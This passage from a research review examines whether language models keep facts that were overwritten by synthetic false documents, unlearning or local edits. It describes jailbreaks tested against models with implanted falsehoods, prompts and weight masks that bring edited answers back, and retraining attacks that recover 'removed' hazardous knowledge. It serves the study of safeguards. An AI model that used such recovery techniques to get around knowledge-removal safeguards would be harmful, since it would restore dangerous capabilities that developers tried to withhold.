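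To study residual influence, it is more useful to ask what the model can still do with the original fact. Researchers can test this without deciding whether the model believes the falsehood.

### Leaving the implanted fact out of the test

Most of these tests measure how well the falsehood holds up against the truth. A version of McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified memory test, with the implanted fact left out, would instead measure what remains of the original fact. For an overwritten cake model, the options could be 350°F, 250°F, 550°F and 650°F. A model that picked the temperature nearest to the implanted 450°F would be as likely to pick 550°F as 350°F.

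The control should be a model that trained on the same false documents but never learned the original facts. Otherwise, clues in those documents might explain a difference in scores. The facts should also be hard to guess, unlike the baking temperature. The correct answer should appear equally often in each position.

Suppose a developer overwrites 100 facts and asks one four-option question about each. All the numbers in this example are invented. The control gets 25 questions right, as expected from guessing. The target model gets 95 right before overwriting and 60 afterwards. If it answers correctly whenever the original fact is available and otherwise does as well as the control, its accuracy is

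A = k + (1 − k)g,

where k is the share of facts still available and g is the control's accuracy. Rearranging gives

k = (A − g) / (1 − g) = (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.47.

The same calculation gives 0.93 for the model before overwriting, so about half of the facts available to it then would still be available afterward. The observed gap between the overwritten model and the control is 35 percentage points, but with only 100 questions, the true gap could be anywhere from about 22 to 48 points.

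A score near 95 would mean the model had kept nearly all of the original facts but chose the falsehoods over them when both were available. This would resemble McCloskey and Zaragoza's conclusion about eyewitnesses. A score near 25 would mean the test had detected no trace of the original facts, although further training might still recover them. A score well below 25 would also be a sign of residual influence, because a model cannot systematically avoid the true answers unless something in its weights distinguishes them from the other options.

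This part of the test measures recognition. To measure inference, the developer would add questions whose answers depend on each fact but that mention neither the original nor the falsehood, and count how often the model's answers fit the original. These questions should cover only facts for which the model gives the falsehood when asked directly. Otherwise, a high count could mean that the overwriting had failed.

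Suppose the control's answers follow the original fact in 10% of cases and the overwritten model's answers do so in 30%. The difference of 20 percentage points would be the counterpart of the continued influence effect. The two parts of the test have four possible combinations of results.

| Recognises the original fact more often than the control | Draws inferences from it more often than the control | Interpretation |
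|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The original fact is available and still affects conclusions, as in people |
| Yes | No | The original fact is available but the model reasons from the falsehood, as with gravity |
| No | Yes | Related knowledge may still carry the effects of a fact that the model cannot identify |
| No | No | Behaviour shows no residual influence, though retraining might |

Only the first row would support a close comparison with the warehouse experiments. The third would be harder to interpret because a model might have lost a temperature but kept a dozen facts about ovens learned alongside it. Those facts could lead its inferences in the same direction. The control would need to lack the original fact but have as much of this related knowledge as possible.

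### How close existing studies come

No published study appears to have run this full test on a model overwritten with falsehoods. Wang and colleagues' four-option knowledge questions sometimes leave out the original fact, but they include the implanted one, so they measure the implanted fact's influence instead. Sutradhar and Roger come closer with questions that assume the original fact and do not mention the falsehood, so a model must contradict the question to maintain it. Models trained with standard SDF contradicted the question more often than models given the falsehood in a marked part of their prompt. But a model that accepts the question's premise may simply be deferring to the user, so the result does not show whether it recognises the original fact.

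*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of unlearning, matches the recognition test more closely. It used ten four-option questions and presented each in all 24 possible answer orders. The model answered 227 of the 240 versions correctly before unlearning (94.6%) and 114 afterwards (47.5%). If a model without the knowledge would score 25%, the formula above gives a k of 0.93 before unlearning and 0.30 afterwards, so about a third of the original knowledge remained available.

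This estimate is very rough because the 240 versions cover only ten questions, and the 25% is an assumption rather than the measured score of a model that never learned the facts. The training also aimed to remove claims without replacing them with falsehoods. Still, the result shows why a large drop in accuracy does not establish that the knowledge is gone.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that, for five unlearning methods and in most of the models tested, questions that required several steps of reasoning recovered more of the supposedly removed knowledge than direct questions did. The paper attributes this to unlearning suppressing the direct route to a fact but leaving much of the related knowledge in place. This looks more like continued influence than any result from the SDF experiments does, since indirect questions revealed information that direct ones missed. However,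 a longer question can contain more clues, and only a control model that never learned the facts could show how many of the unlearned model's correct answers depended on what it had learned before unlearning.

Replacing a fact may also affect a model differently from suppressing it. Unlearning can leave a gap, which the model might fill from related knowledge. SDF instead gives the model a detailed alternative to reason from, as the petrol-soaked rags did for Johnson and Seifert's students. This may explain why the original fact seems to affect inference more after unlearning than after SDF, but no experiment has compared the two methods on the same facts and questions.

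*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) proposes classifying knowledge as concealed if a prompt can recover it, and as erased if no prompt can, even if further training could. By this standard, the true law was concealed in the gravity models, because a request for criticism was enough to recover it. The paper also compares its measurements with a baseline of items the model does not know, which serves much the same purpose as a never-learned control.

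The control is probably the main practical obstacle to running the full test, because filtering a fact out of pretraining requires training a model from scratch. Researchers could use less compute by testing invented facts instead. They would start with two copies of the same pretrained model, then train one on the invented "originals" followed by conflicting falsehoods, and the other only on the falsehoods. Neither copy could have learned the originals in pretraining. However, a fact learned from a few thousand synthetic documents may be easier to displace than one that appeared throughout pretraining, so this version could underestimate how much hazardous knowledge survives.

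## Traces of the original fact inside the network

A model that never states the original fact may still encode it, so researchers also look for traces in its internal activity. The evidence is clearest for local edits, which usually suppress the original fact without removing it. For SDF, researchers have mostly measured whether the model represents the falsehood as true, which doesn't show whether it still encodes the original fact.

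### How a truth probe works

When a language model reads a statement, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, known as *activations*. A truth probe uses these numbers to predict whether the model treats the statement as true. To build the simplest kind, a researcher gives the model many statements whose truth is not in doubt and records the activations at one layer for the last token of each. The researcher then averages the activations separately for the true and the false statements. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

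w = μ_T − μ_F.

A new statement with activations h gets the score

s = w · (h − ½(μ_T + μ_F)),

which is positive if h is closer to the average for true statements and negative if it is closer to the average for false ones. Suppose each statement had two activations instead of thousands, with averages of (4, 1) for true statements and (2, 3) for false ones. Then w is (2, −2) and the midpoint is (3, 2). A new statement at (3.5, 1) would score 2 × 0.5 + (−2) × (−1) = 3, so the probe would class it as true.

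Slocum and colleagues used a related method, logistic regression. It also multiplies the activations by a list of weights, but it uses the weights that best separate the true examples from the false ones.

Either kind of probe measures resemblance to the true and false examples it was built from, so it can pick up anything that distinguished the two sets, such as how familiar their wording was. Researchers therefore check the probe on other sets of statements. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

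Testing a probe on deliberately implanted beliefs is also hard. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers cannot assume SDF has produced the intended belief. Checking whether it has requires much the same methods as finding out what any other model believes.

### Probe results on implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary probes on layer 35 of the overwritten Llama 70B models, using 200 general-knowledge questions with true or false answers. They then turned each forced-choice question about an implanted fact into two statements, one giving the implanted answer and the other the original. They measured how often the probe classed the implanted statement as true and the original as false. This rate was high for most falsehoods, and the main exceptions were the egregious ones.

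A probe can class the original fact as false while the fact remains intact in the weights. The probes gave similar results for the models whose knowledge had been overwritten and for a model that had the falsehood only in its prompt. The prompted model's weights had not changed, so it must still have had the original fact. The probe results therefore don't establish that the overwritten models had lost the original facts or come to reject them.

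Sutradhar and Roger found no internal sign that a model treats its own implanted falsehood as false, but their result leaves the same possibility open. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates which words the activity partway through the network is pushing the model towards. They counted words such as "false" but not the original answers, so they could have missed a model that accepts 450°F but still encodes 350°F.

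Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 facts, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each fact. The probe could therefore succeed only if the difference carried over to facts outside its training data.

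These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The probes' training included true implanted facts as a control, because without them a probe could succeed by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents. When the researchers left these true facts out, the probe detected more of the falsehoods about events before the cutoff but still missed every one about events after it.

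This pattern would be expected if the original facts had left traces, since the falsehoods about events after the cutoff had no original fact to conflict with. But the wording of the synthetic documents could also explain it. When Slocum and colleagues broke one probe down into more interpretable features, they unexpectedly found some that responded to hypothetical scenarios and others that responded to how normal a text seemed. The probe may therefore have been detecting expressions of surprise in the documents. Comparing against implanted true facts only partly controls for this, because the documents about true facts presumably presented them as less surprising.

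### Why detecting a falsehood does not reveal the original fact

A probe that classifies 450°F as false does not show that the model still stores the usual temperature, 350°F. The model might have lost that fact and still infer from other knowledge that 450°F is too hot. The probe gives each statement a single score, and a low score for 450°F does not identify the correct temperature.

A researcher could look for the original fact by using a probe to score several candidate answers, as Gekhman and colleagues did with models that had not been overwritten. For the cake model, the candidates could be the four temperatures from the previous section's recognition test, which leaves out the implanted 450°F. If the probe ranked the original answer first much more often than it did in a control model that had never learned the fact, the weights would have to contain some information about that answer.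 Slocum and colleagues' probes cannot provide this evidence because they compared only the implanted and original answers.

Detecting the falsehood could still matter to a developer, because one argument for overwriting is that an attacker will believe the false answer. Someone with a reliable probe could learn that the answer was wrong, but not what the right answer was.

Traces of the implanted falsehood are easier to find than traces of the original fact. Slocum and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on synthetic documents without the tag they normally add. They compared its average activations on 2,000 unrelated web texts with those of the original model. When they translated the difference into tokens, many of the top 20 concerned the falsehood. Using fewer synthetic documents or mixing in more web text weakened the trace. This kind of comparison could reveal which subject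 a developer had overwritten, but it mainly recovers the content of the false documents.

### Local edits that suppress the original fact

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes *superficial editing*, in which a locally edited model gives the new answer to an ordinary question but returns to the original answer when certain text precedes the question. For example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as president of the United States named Joe Biden again when the prompt began by asking whether Biden was president.

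The researchers tried three kinds of opening text. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B after edits with AlphaEdit and two older methods, ROME and MEMIT. In ordinary tests, all three methods made the new answer more probable than the original in every case.

| Text before the question | AlphaEdit | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summary of the original answer | 73% | 55% | 53% |
| The original answer, repeated | 68% | 62% | 40% |
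| A question containing the original answer | 35% | 38% | 37% |

Each percentage is the share of cases in which the model gave the original answer. The percentages do not measure how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which at least one of three editing methods had already proved superficial.

All three kinds of text also contain or describe the original answer. A model that had lost the fact might copy the answer from the prompt, and anyone who could write the prompt would already know the answer. A useful control would put a third answer, neither original nor implanted, in the same position. If the model repeated that answer just as often, copying alone could explain the result.

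Xie and colleagues also traced how the original answer reached the output. Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which work in parallel to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They converted each head's output into a probability for the original answer. A few heads in the later layers strongly favoured it. In the earlier layers, the opening text weakened the new answer, but the original did not overtake it there.

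To test whether these heads affected the answer, the researchers set the output of the most prominent ones to zero. In Llama edited with ROME, the probability of the original answer fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and that of the new answer rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. Across three models and two editing methods, the probability of the original answer fell by 16 to 25 percentage points. The original answer remained more probable than the new one in all six combinations, so these heads accounted for only part of the effect.

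The researchers then split each head's output into separate directions and removed the 10% that contributed most to the original answer. This lowered that answer's probability by 8 to 13 points. So the heads and directions help produce the original answer, but they could be passing on information from the prompt as well as from the weights.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, provide stronger evidence because their prompts did not contain the answer. They looked for a small set of weights that many different edits depend on. If Ŵ is an edited weight matrix and K is a grid of ones and zeros of the same size, then

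Ŵ ⊙ K

multiplies them entry by entry and sets some of the edited weights to zero. The researchers trained one such mask for each combination of model and editing method, using facts from ten relations, and tested it on 1,700 other facts from the same relations.

Before masking, the edited models preferred the original answer to the new one in at most 7.2% of cases. After the masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer, the models preferred the original answer for 68–82% of the test facts, and their top prediction matched the unedited model's for 60–78%. The masks had not been trained on these facts, so they could hardly have supplied thousands of specific answers. The answers must have come from the weights that remained.

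Holmov and colleagues propose that the edit drowns out the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the new answer about 35 times larger than normal, and attention in later layers then favoured this signal. The other parts of those layers behaved much as before. Masking the edited weights removed the excess attention. With the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so most edits seem to depend on the weights that the mask removes.

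The original fact can sometimes be recovered without changing the weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) changed only the input and restored the unedited model's top prediction for 80% of held-out facts across three models and five local editing methods, including AlphaEdit. The restored answer gained support at about the same layers as in the unedited model.

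Baser and colleagues caution that recovering the behaviour does not prove that the fact is intact in a particular place in the model. Their technique also raised unedited models' average accuracy on factual questions from 35.8% to 55.1%, so it may improve factual recall in general as well as counteract the edit. Still, the held-out answers had to come largely from the model, and the result agrees with the masking experiments.

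### Likelihood that survives forgetting

A model can also lose the ability to state a fact but still assign the statement a much higher probability than it did before learning it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. The model saw the same statement repeatedly in two formats in one version of the experiment, and 24 varied examples of each fact in another.

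After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered only 1% of questions about the earlier ones, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. The researchers then measured how much of the original learning remained. Let L₀ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gave a statement before learning it, L₁ the value immediately after learning it, and L₂ the value at the end. The share of the gain that remained is

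r = (L₂ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀).

In 54 cases across three training runs, the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. The median r in these cases was 0.69, so the model typically kept 69% of the likelihood gain for facts it could no longer state. Training on varied examples produced only three such cases.

This 69% is measured on a logarithmic scale. If a statement's log-probability rose from −40 to −10 during training and then fell to −19.3, r would be 0.69. The statement would be about 11,000 times less probable than just after training, but still about a billion times more probable than before it. A fact can therefore leave a very strong trace even when the model gives another answer. In the forgotten cases, 68.8% of the wrong responses contained content from a fact taught later.

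O'Neill and colleagues say they have not shown that the forgotten facts can be recovered. The measure covers a whole statement, so a model that remembered the invented word "Zorvathine" but not how the metal behaves would keep some of the gain. The later training might also have made all short statements in the same formats more likely. Comparing the statement with a false version, such as one in which Zorvathine melts when heated, would help separate these effects from memory of the fact.

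General damage to the model is another possible explanation for the wrong answers. When the researchers put the facts back in the prompt, the models trained on varied examples correctly answered 77.4% of questions that required using them. But the researchers didn't run this check on the models trained on repeated statements, which accounted for nearly all the forgotten facts. Even with varied examples, average performance on a small general benchmark fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

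The experiment also differs from overwriting because the model had learned the original facts recently through finetuning, not from many documents in pretraining, and the later facts were about other subjects and didn't contradict the earlier ones. A fact well established in pretraining might leave a stronger trace than one sentence about Zorvathine, but tens of thousands of documents that contradict the fact might also weaken that trace more.

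### What the evidence implies for hazardous knowledge

There is strong evidence that local edits leave the original fact in place. Holmov and colleagues and Baser and colleagues used different interventions, and each team restored most of the original answers for facts it had not used to develop its intervention. If the original fact does remain, that would also help explain why AlphaEdit did so poorly in Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief.

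It is less clear that SDF works the same way. ROME and MEMIT change one layer or a few neighbouring ones, so later layers can still contribute to the original answer. SDF trains the model on thousands of varied documents and can adjust weights throughout the network. It might still add a strong signal that drowns out the original fact. The success of very small weight changes is consistent with this, but the masking results do not establish it.

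For SDF, the internal evidence matches behaviour best when the falsehood is egregious. Ordinary probes often fail to class these falsehoods as true, and models often reject them when asked for a critique. When a probe classes a more plausible falsehood as true, the model may have lost the original fact, or it may have kept the fact but now represent it as false.

O'Neill and colleagues' measure could help distinguish these possibilities. A researcher could track the log-probability of the original answer before and after SDF, and of wrong answers the model was not trained on. Churina and colleagues tracked the difference between the correct answer and the false one, but that difference can shrink because the false answer gained probability, because the correct one lost it, or both. If 350°F, the original answer, stayed far more probable than 250°F or 550°F after training on 450°F, the original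 fact would probably still be influencing the model.

None of these experiments used hazardous facts. If such facts resemble the subtle class, ordinary probes would probably classify their false versions as true, while the stricter probes might still distinguish those versions from genuine knowledge. Neither result would show whether the dangerous details remained. The models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on filtered data could serve as controls that never learned the facts. Retraining the overwritten model would be a more direct test, because it can bring back original answers for which the probes give only indirect evidence.

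## Overwriting hazardous knowledge and recovering it by further training

Wang and colleagues used SDF to overwrite a model's knowledge of four hazardous subjects, and the model gave the false answers even when jailbroken. They did not test whether further training would restore the original facts. Other researchers have run such tests, but on models altered with other methods, so the evidence on recovery after SDF is indirect.

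### The trial on hazardous subjects

Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on false documents about four subjects: a toxin, an illegal drug, an incendiary weapon and breaking into a high-security laboratory. They used the same jailbreak on the original and overwritten models, and the overwritten ones almost always gave the false version. A second, automated attack worked on the overwritten models but not on the original, and every harmful answer it produced was false.

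The model therefore answered direct questions with the falsehoods instead of the original facts. But a model can repeat an implanted falsehood when asked directly and still favor the truth when it compares the two, as happened with the false law of gravity. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison for the hazardous subjects, and no questions that depended on the original facts without asking for them.

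The training had little effect on general ability. For the toxin and the drug, the researchers also checked scores on a college chemistry test, and the scores did not fall.

The models did become slightly less safe. Their score on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 0.96 to 0.90, where higher is safer. If the score is roughly the share of safe responses, unsafe ones rose from 4% to 10%. HarmBench covers many subjects on which the researchers had not overwritten the models' knowledge, and a model that complies more often may give accurate help with those.

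The cause of the drop is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues note that even harmless finetuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The falsehoods may also have contributed, since *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found that finetuning on false facts can itself make a model misaligned, and that the degree depends on how the training data presented them. A control model trained on the same amount of true text would help separate these explanations.

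Wang and colleagues list several other things they did not test. A model with tools might still be able to help with a dangerous task, for example by looking up what it no longer states correctly. A model that works for a long time might gradually correct its beliefs as it finds contrary information. The falsehoods might also make answers on related harmless subjects less reliable, although preliminary checks suggested otherwise. Wang and colleagues also did not test whether further finetuning could undo the overwriting.

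### Removal and hiding

Earlier tests of unlearning often measured how quickly a model relearned the missing facts. Quick relearning suggests that the facts were still in the model, but no one knew how many training steps a model without them would need. Deeb and Roger designed the retraining test to avoid this problem. Retraining leaves out the held-out facts, so a correct answer about them must come from what the model's weights already contained, from a clue in the other facts, or from luck.

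Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed only if the mutual information between the treated weights and the right answer is zero. High accuracy after retraining rules this out. Consider questions with two equally likely answers, where each right answer carries one bit of information. If a retrained model answers a share p of these questions correctly, and the retraining facts give no clues about them, its weights must have contained on average at least

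1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per question. At 90% accuracy, this is 0.53 bits. At 50%, it is zero, though this is only a minimum.

Overwriting can fail this criterion even if the model has lost the original fact. The implanted answer is false by design, so anyone who knows which answer the developer implanted can rule it out. If there are only two possible answers, this leaves the true one. With four equally plausible answers and a falsehood chosen at random, it reveals log₂(4/3), or about 0.42, of the 2 bits needed to identify the true answer. With 100 plausible answers, it reveals about 0.014 bits. Falsifying a quantity that could take many values therefore reveals much less than reversing a yes-or-no fact.

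### Training on every wrong answer

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted facts while training it normally on other text. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up. The third method is closest to overwriting, because it trains the model on false statements.

This third method produces a statement for every wrong answer to each four-option question. For example, one question in the study is when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain, with the options 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. The correct year is 1975, so the model would train on three statements, each giving one of the other years.

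The researchers tested facts the model had learned in pretraining, including the dates of twentieth-century events and general academic knowledge. They also used biology and cybersecurity questions from the WMDP benchmark as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Many of these questions overlapped, and retraining on one could have let the model infer the answer to another, so the researchers filtered them aggressively, from 3,260 to 785.

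The researchers divided each set of facts into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They used ordinary prose for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the retraining and testing.

Before retraining, gradient difference and RMU greatly reduced accuracy, while training on wrong answers reduced it less. When the researchers limited the loss of accuracy on other material to 5%, all three methods had recovery rates of at least 88% on the pretrained facts after retraining. Most of the information had evidently stayed in the weights.

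Retraining brought back most of the dates even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%. The need to preserve the model's other abilities was therefore not the main obstacle to removing the facts.

Training on every wrong answer leaves the correct answer as the only option missing from the false statements. A retrained model could therefore learn to choose whichever option it had not recently seen, even if it had lost the original fact. But this strategy should also have worked on facts that Deeb and Roger taught by finetuning, and the recovery rate for those facts was low. The high recovery rate for pretrained facts is thus more likely to reflect what the model learned in pretraining.

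### How to read a recovery rate

A model that has lost every fact can still have a recovery rate above zero, because it can guess. Suppose that, after retraining, a never-overwritten model gets 80% of the held-out questions right and an overwritten model gets 72%. The recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%. If the overwritten model only guessed among four options, it would get 25% right, which is a recovery rate of 31%.

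Subtracting the guessing rate g from both scores gives a more meaningful figure:

adjusted recovery = (A − g) / (B − g),

where A is the overwritten model's accuracy after retraining and B is the never-overwritten model's. The table shows this for invented scores, with g at 25%.

| Never-overwritten model | Overwritten model | Recovery rate | Adjusted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 90% | 85% |
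| 80% | 25% | 31% | 0% |
| 50% | 45% | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 0% |

The meaning of a recovery rate thus depends on how well the never-overwritten model does. A rate of 50% would indicate substantial recovery on an easy test but none on a hard one. Deeb and Roger's 88% is well above what guessing would produce, unless the never-overwritten model was itself close to guessing.

Even 25% may be too low a baseline. O'Brien and colleagues found that some questions in the biology part of WMDP can be answered from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option gives an accuracy of 46%, and three language models all answered 32% of the questions correctly when they saw only the options. After the researchers removed those questions, models pretrained on filtered data still scored about 34%, compared with 43% for the unfiltered model. The filtered models may have learned a little of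 the missing subject or inferred some answers from general biology.

This changes the adjusted recovery considerably. If, after retraining, an overwritten model scored 38% on these questions and we take 43% as the never-overwritten model's score, the adjusted recovery would be 72% with a baseline of 25% but only 44% with a baseline of 34%. The never-learned control should go through the same retraining as the overwritten model, so that both learn the format of the test.

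### Facts taught by finetuning

Deeb and Roger also finetuned a model on random names and birth years, then tried to make it unlearn them. Because the years were random, a model could not have guessed them or learned them in pretraining. A control model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after retraining. This is slightly above the 25% expected by chance, but they report the best result from several settings, which tends to select lucky scores.

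The recovery rate for the birthdays was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. If the original model got nearly all of them right, this means an accuracy of about 35% or less, not much better than the control. These two methods may have removed most of the information. The recovery rate after RMU was still high.

A mistake in the data first led to the opposite conclusion. Some names in the original birthday data appeared more than once with different years, and retraining recovered the facts. A reviewer's question led the researchers to notice the duplicates. After they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery after these two methods disappeared.

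Deeb and Roger suspect that finetuning makes relatively superficial changes that later training can easily reverse. They tested only one set of finetuned facts, so the difference between pretraining and finetuning needs more study. Still, this difference is a reason to distrust experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them, because they could make an unlearning method look much more effective than it would be on hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

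This difference may also help explain why overwriting can be effective but fragile. SDF implants the false fact by finetuning, while the model learned the original fact in pretraining. If facts from finetuning are generally easier to remove, later training might remove the falsehood and leave the original, though no one has tested this directly for SDF.

Another birthday experiment shows that the retraining test can detect knowledge the researchers had deliberately hidden. They taught the model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some birthdays by changing only the second half, so the weights trained on the facts stayed the same during unlearning. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays, compared with 82% on the others. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

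A low recovery rate still does not prove that the knowledge was removed. The test relies on the facts being hidden in a similar way, so that recovering some of them also recovers the rest. Deeb and Roger note that it could fail if each fact were hidden in a different part of the model. They also acknowledge that a model may be safe without complete removal if the information is hard enough to reach.

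### Several wrong answers or one false account

Deeb and Roger's results do not settle whether SDF removes the original facts. A model trained on three wrong dates for one event has no consistent falsehood to learn, so it can predict the statements best by dividing its probability among the three dates. SDF trains the model on one coherent account in place of the original, which may change its weights differently. It is hard to predict whether this makes the original fact easier or harder to recover.

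The coherence that makes SDF effective also makes the retraining test harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger's test requires independent facts, but a convincing false account contains claims that support one another. If retraining corrects some of them, the model might infer the truth about others without having retained it. A fair test of SDF would need many false accounts, each with at least one claim whose true version the model could not infer from the corrected ones.

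Fabien Roger, who worked on both Deeb and Roger's study and Wang and colleagues' trial, has proposed another standard. A developer would implant 100 false facts, train the model to distinguish 50 of them from true facts, and test whether it could identify the other 50. The overwriting would pass if the model could not identify them. Roger thinks training on examples is a very efficient way to make a model use what it knows. Prompts alone might not be enough with a powerful model that recognises when researchers are testing it.

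Roger expected both the models in Wang and colleagues' experiments and the models trained on wrong answers in his own study to fail this standard, but neither paper reports the experiment. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar test for future work, which a model would pass if it could not tell true beliefs from implanted ones even after being finetuned to do so.

In the closest published test, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on some implanted facts and tested them on others. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, which partly supports Roger's prediction. Finetuning might detect falsehoods that the probes missed, because it can change how the whole model processes a statement, whereas a probe only reads existing activity.

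Like those probes, Roger's standard tests whether a model can detect falsehoods, not whether it still has the original facts, so it needs similar controls. A model that had lost the original facts could still fail it. The number of test statements also matters, because a model guessing on 50 held-out statements, half of them true, would get 32 or more right about 3% of the time.

### Adding falsehoods to a filtered model

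O'Brien and colleagues expected false documents to strengthen the protection that filtering provides. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite a collection of biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other changed the text radically and repeatedly brought in high-school cell biology. After filtering out the accurate documents, they mixed the rewritten ones into the final phase of pretraining.

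The false documents seemed to slightly slow the relearning of hazardous biology, as measured by multiple-choice tests. Otherwise, they did not improve on filtering alone, and they often raised the models' scores on questions meant to measure hazardous knowledge. The researchers found this surprising, partly because Wang and colleagues' trial had succeeded.

They suggest that the documents may have made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped the models guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. They also suggest that the falsehoods may have contradicted one another, because Claude rewrote each document separately, without a shared description of a false world. The second explanation fits the finding that SDF works best when the documents are consistent.

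The experiment only partly tests overwriting, because filtering had already removed most of the original facts from the training data, leaving little for the falsehoods to displace. It does show that a model's score on a hazardous subject can rise after training on falsehoods, even when the model has little knowledge of the subject to recover. A rise in accuracy during an overwriting experiment therefore does not establish that the original facts have returned.

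In a smaller experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights to answer harmful requests with incompetent advice. This training was largely ineffective against later attacks. The models had learned from examples of bad answers rather than documents about a consistent false world, so this result is also weak evidence about SDF.

Filtering has a clearer advantage when someone retrains the model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, while training on ordinary web text or a few hundred examples can undo many methods that act on a finished model. The comparison is not entirely fair to overwriting, though, because no one has tested a model treated with SDF against the same retraining.

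### Unlearning the falsehoods

If the original facts remain in the model after overwriting, removing the falsehoods might bring those facts back without anyone restating them. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with facts about 50 famous people, such as where they were born.

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, which answered 65.8% of 1,051 questions correctly. GPT-4 wrote 3,000 passages containing false answers, and each falsehood appeared about 60 times. Some versions of the passages also included up to five true facts about unrelated subjects for every five falsehoods. The researchers finetuned the model on each version, then tried to make it unlearn the passages. They never gave it the correct answers.

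Passages with the most unrelated facts reduced accuracy the most, to 44.5%, compared with 61.5% for passages containing only falsehoods. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that the unrelated facts made the passages longer and more varied, which agrees with Slocum and colleagues' finding that variety helps a model use an implanted fact.

The unlearning method *negative preference optimisation* (NPO) brought the most damaged model back to 63.9% accuracy, recovering 91% of what it had lost. Other methods stopped the model from giving the false answers but didn't bring back the correct ones. The table covers the questions that one model answered correctly before the false training but not after it.

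| Unlearning method | Original answer returned | New wrong answer | False answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| KL divergence | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| Gradient ascent | 21% | 66% | 12% |

Gradient ascent makes the false passages less probable by running training in reverse. KL divergence pushes the model's predictions for the passages away from those it made after the false training. Both can push too far and damage other knowledge. NPO reduces the push as the false text becomes less probable. If r is the probability of a token divided by its probability just after the false training, the strength of the push is proportional to

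2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ),

where β is a setting chosen by the researchers. With β at 1, the strength starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the token has become a tenth as probable. Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength, which probably explains some of the difference.

The model's probabilities support the same account. Training on falsehoods lowered the probability of the original answers. NPO raised it again, while gradient ascent shifted probability towards other plausible answers. A model can therefore stop giving an implanted falsehood without returning to the original fact, and a wrong answer after unlearning does not show that the model has lost that fact.

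This is probably the strongest evidence that training on false documents can leave the original facts recoverable. The model could not have learned more than 1,000 specific answers from passages that contradicted them. It might have guessed some, such as a famous person's citizenship or language, but accuracy returned almost to its original level.

However, the false training was much lighter than SDF, and the model still answered many questions correctly afterwards. The model also got worse at recalling similar facts about people the passages didn't mention. It may have learned a general tendency, such as giving wrong answers about birthplaces, instead of a separate false birthplace for each person. A general tendency would be easier to reverse than hundreds of separate falsehoods.

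Rezaei and colleagues also used LoRA for both the false training and the unlearning, so the unlearning could have restored the facts by cancelling the small change that the false training had made. The result is relevant to SDF, which often uses LoRA too, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a developer adjusts all the weights.

Facts that the original model knew well were also more likely to return. Facts such as citizenship returned more often than causes of death or awards. If the same is true of hazardous subjects, the facts the model knew best would be the most likely to return, and these may also be the most useful to an attacker.

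The researchers could recover much less after a different kind of false training. They replaced common names in Wikipedia passages about other people with the names of five of the famous people, so the model learned a confused mixture of other people's lives. Its accuracy on questions about the five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and none of the unlearning methods raised it above 32.4%.

This may mean that widespread, varied contradictions can erase the original facts, or that the unlearning methods could not undo such varied training. SDF implants specific falsehoods, like the passages from GPT-4, but presents them in many contexts, like the altered Wikipedia text. Unlike the Wikipedia text, it gives the model a consistent account, which could make the change easier to reverse.

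### Recovery through unrelated training

Later work has mostly confirmed that unlearning leaves knowledge in the model. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) summarises earlier findings that targeted retraining can often recover dangerous knowledge and that much of it may remain in the weights. Two other studies found that the retraining text does not have to contain the missing facts.

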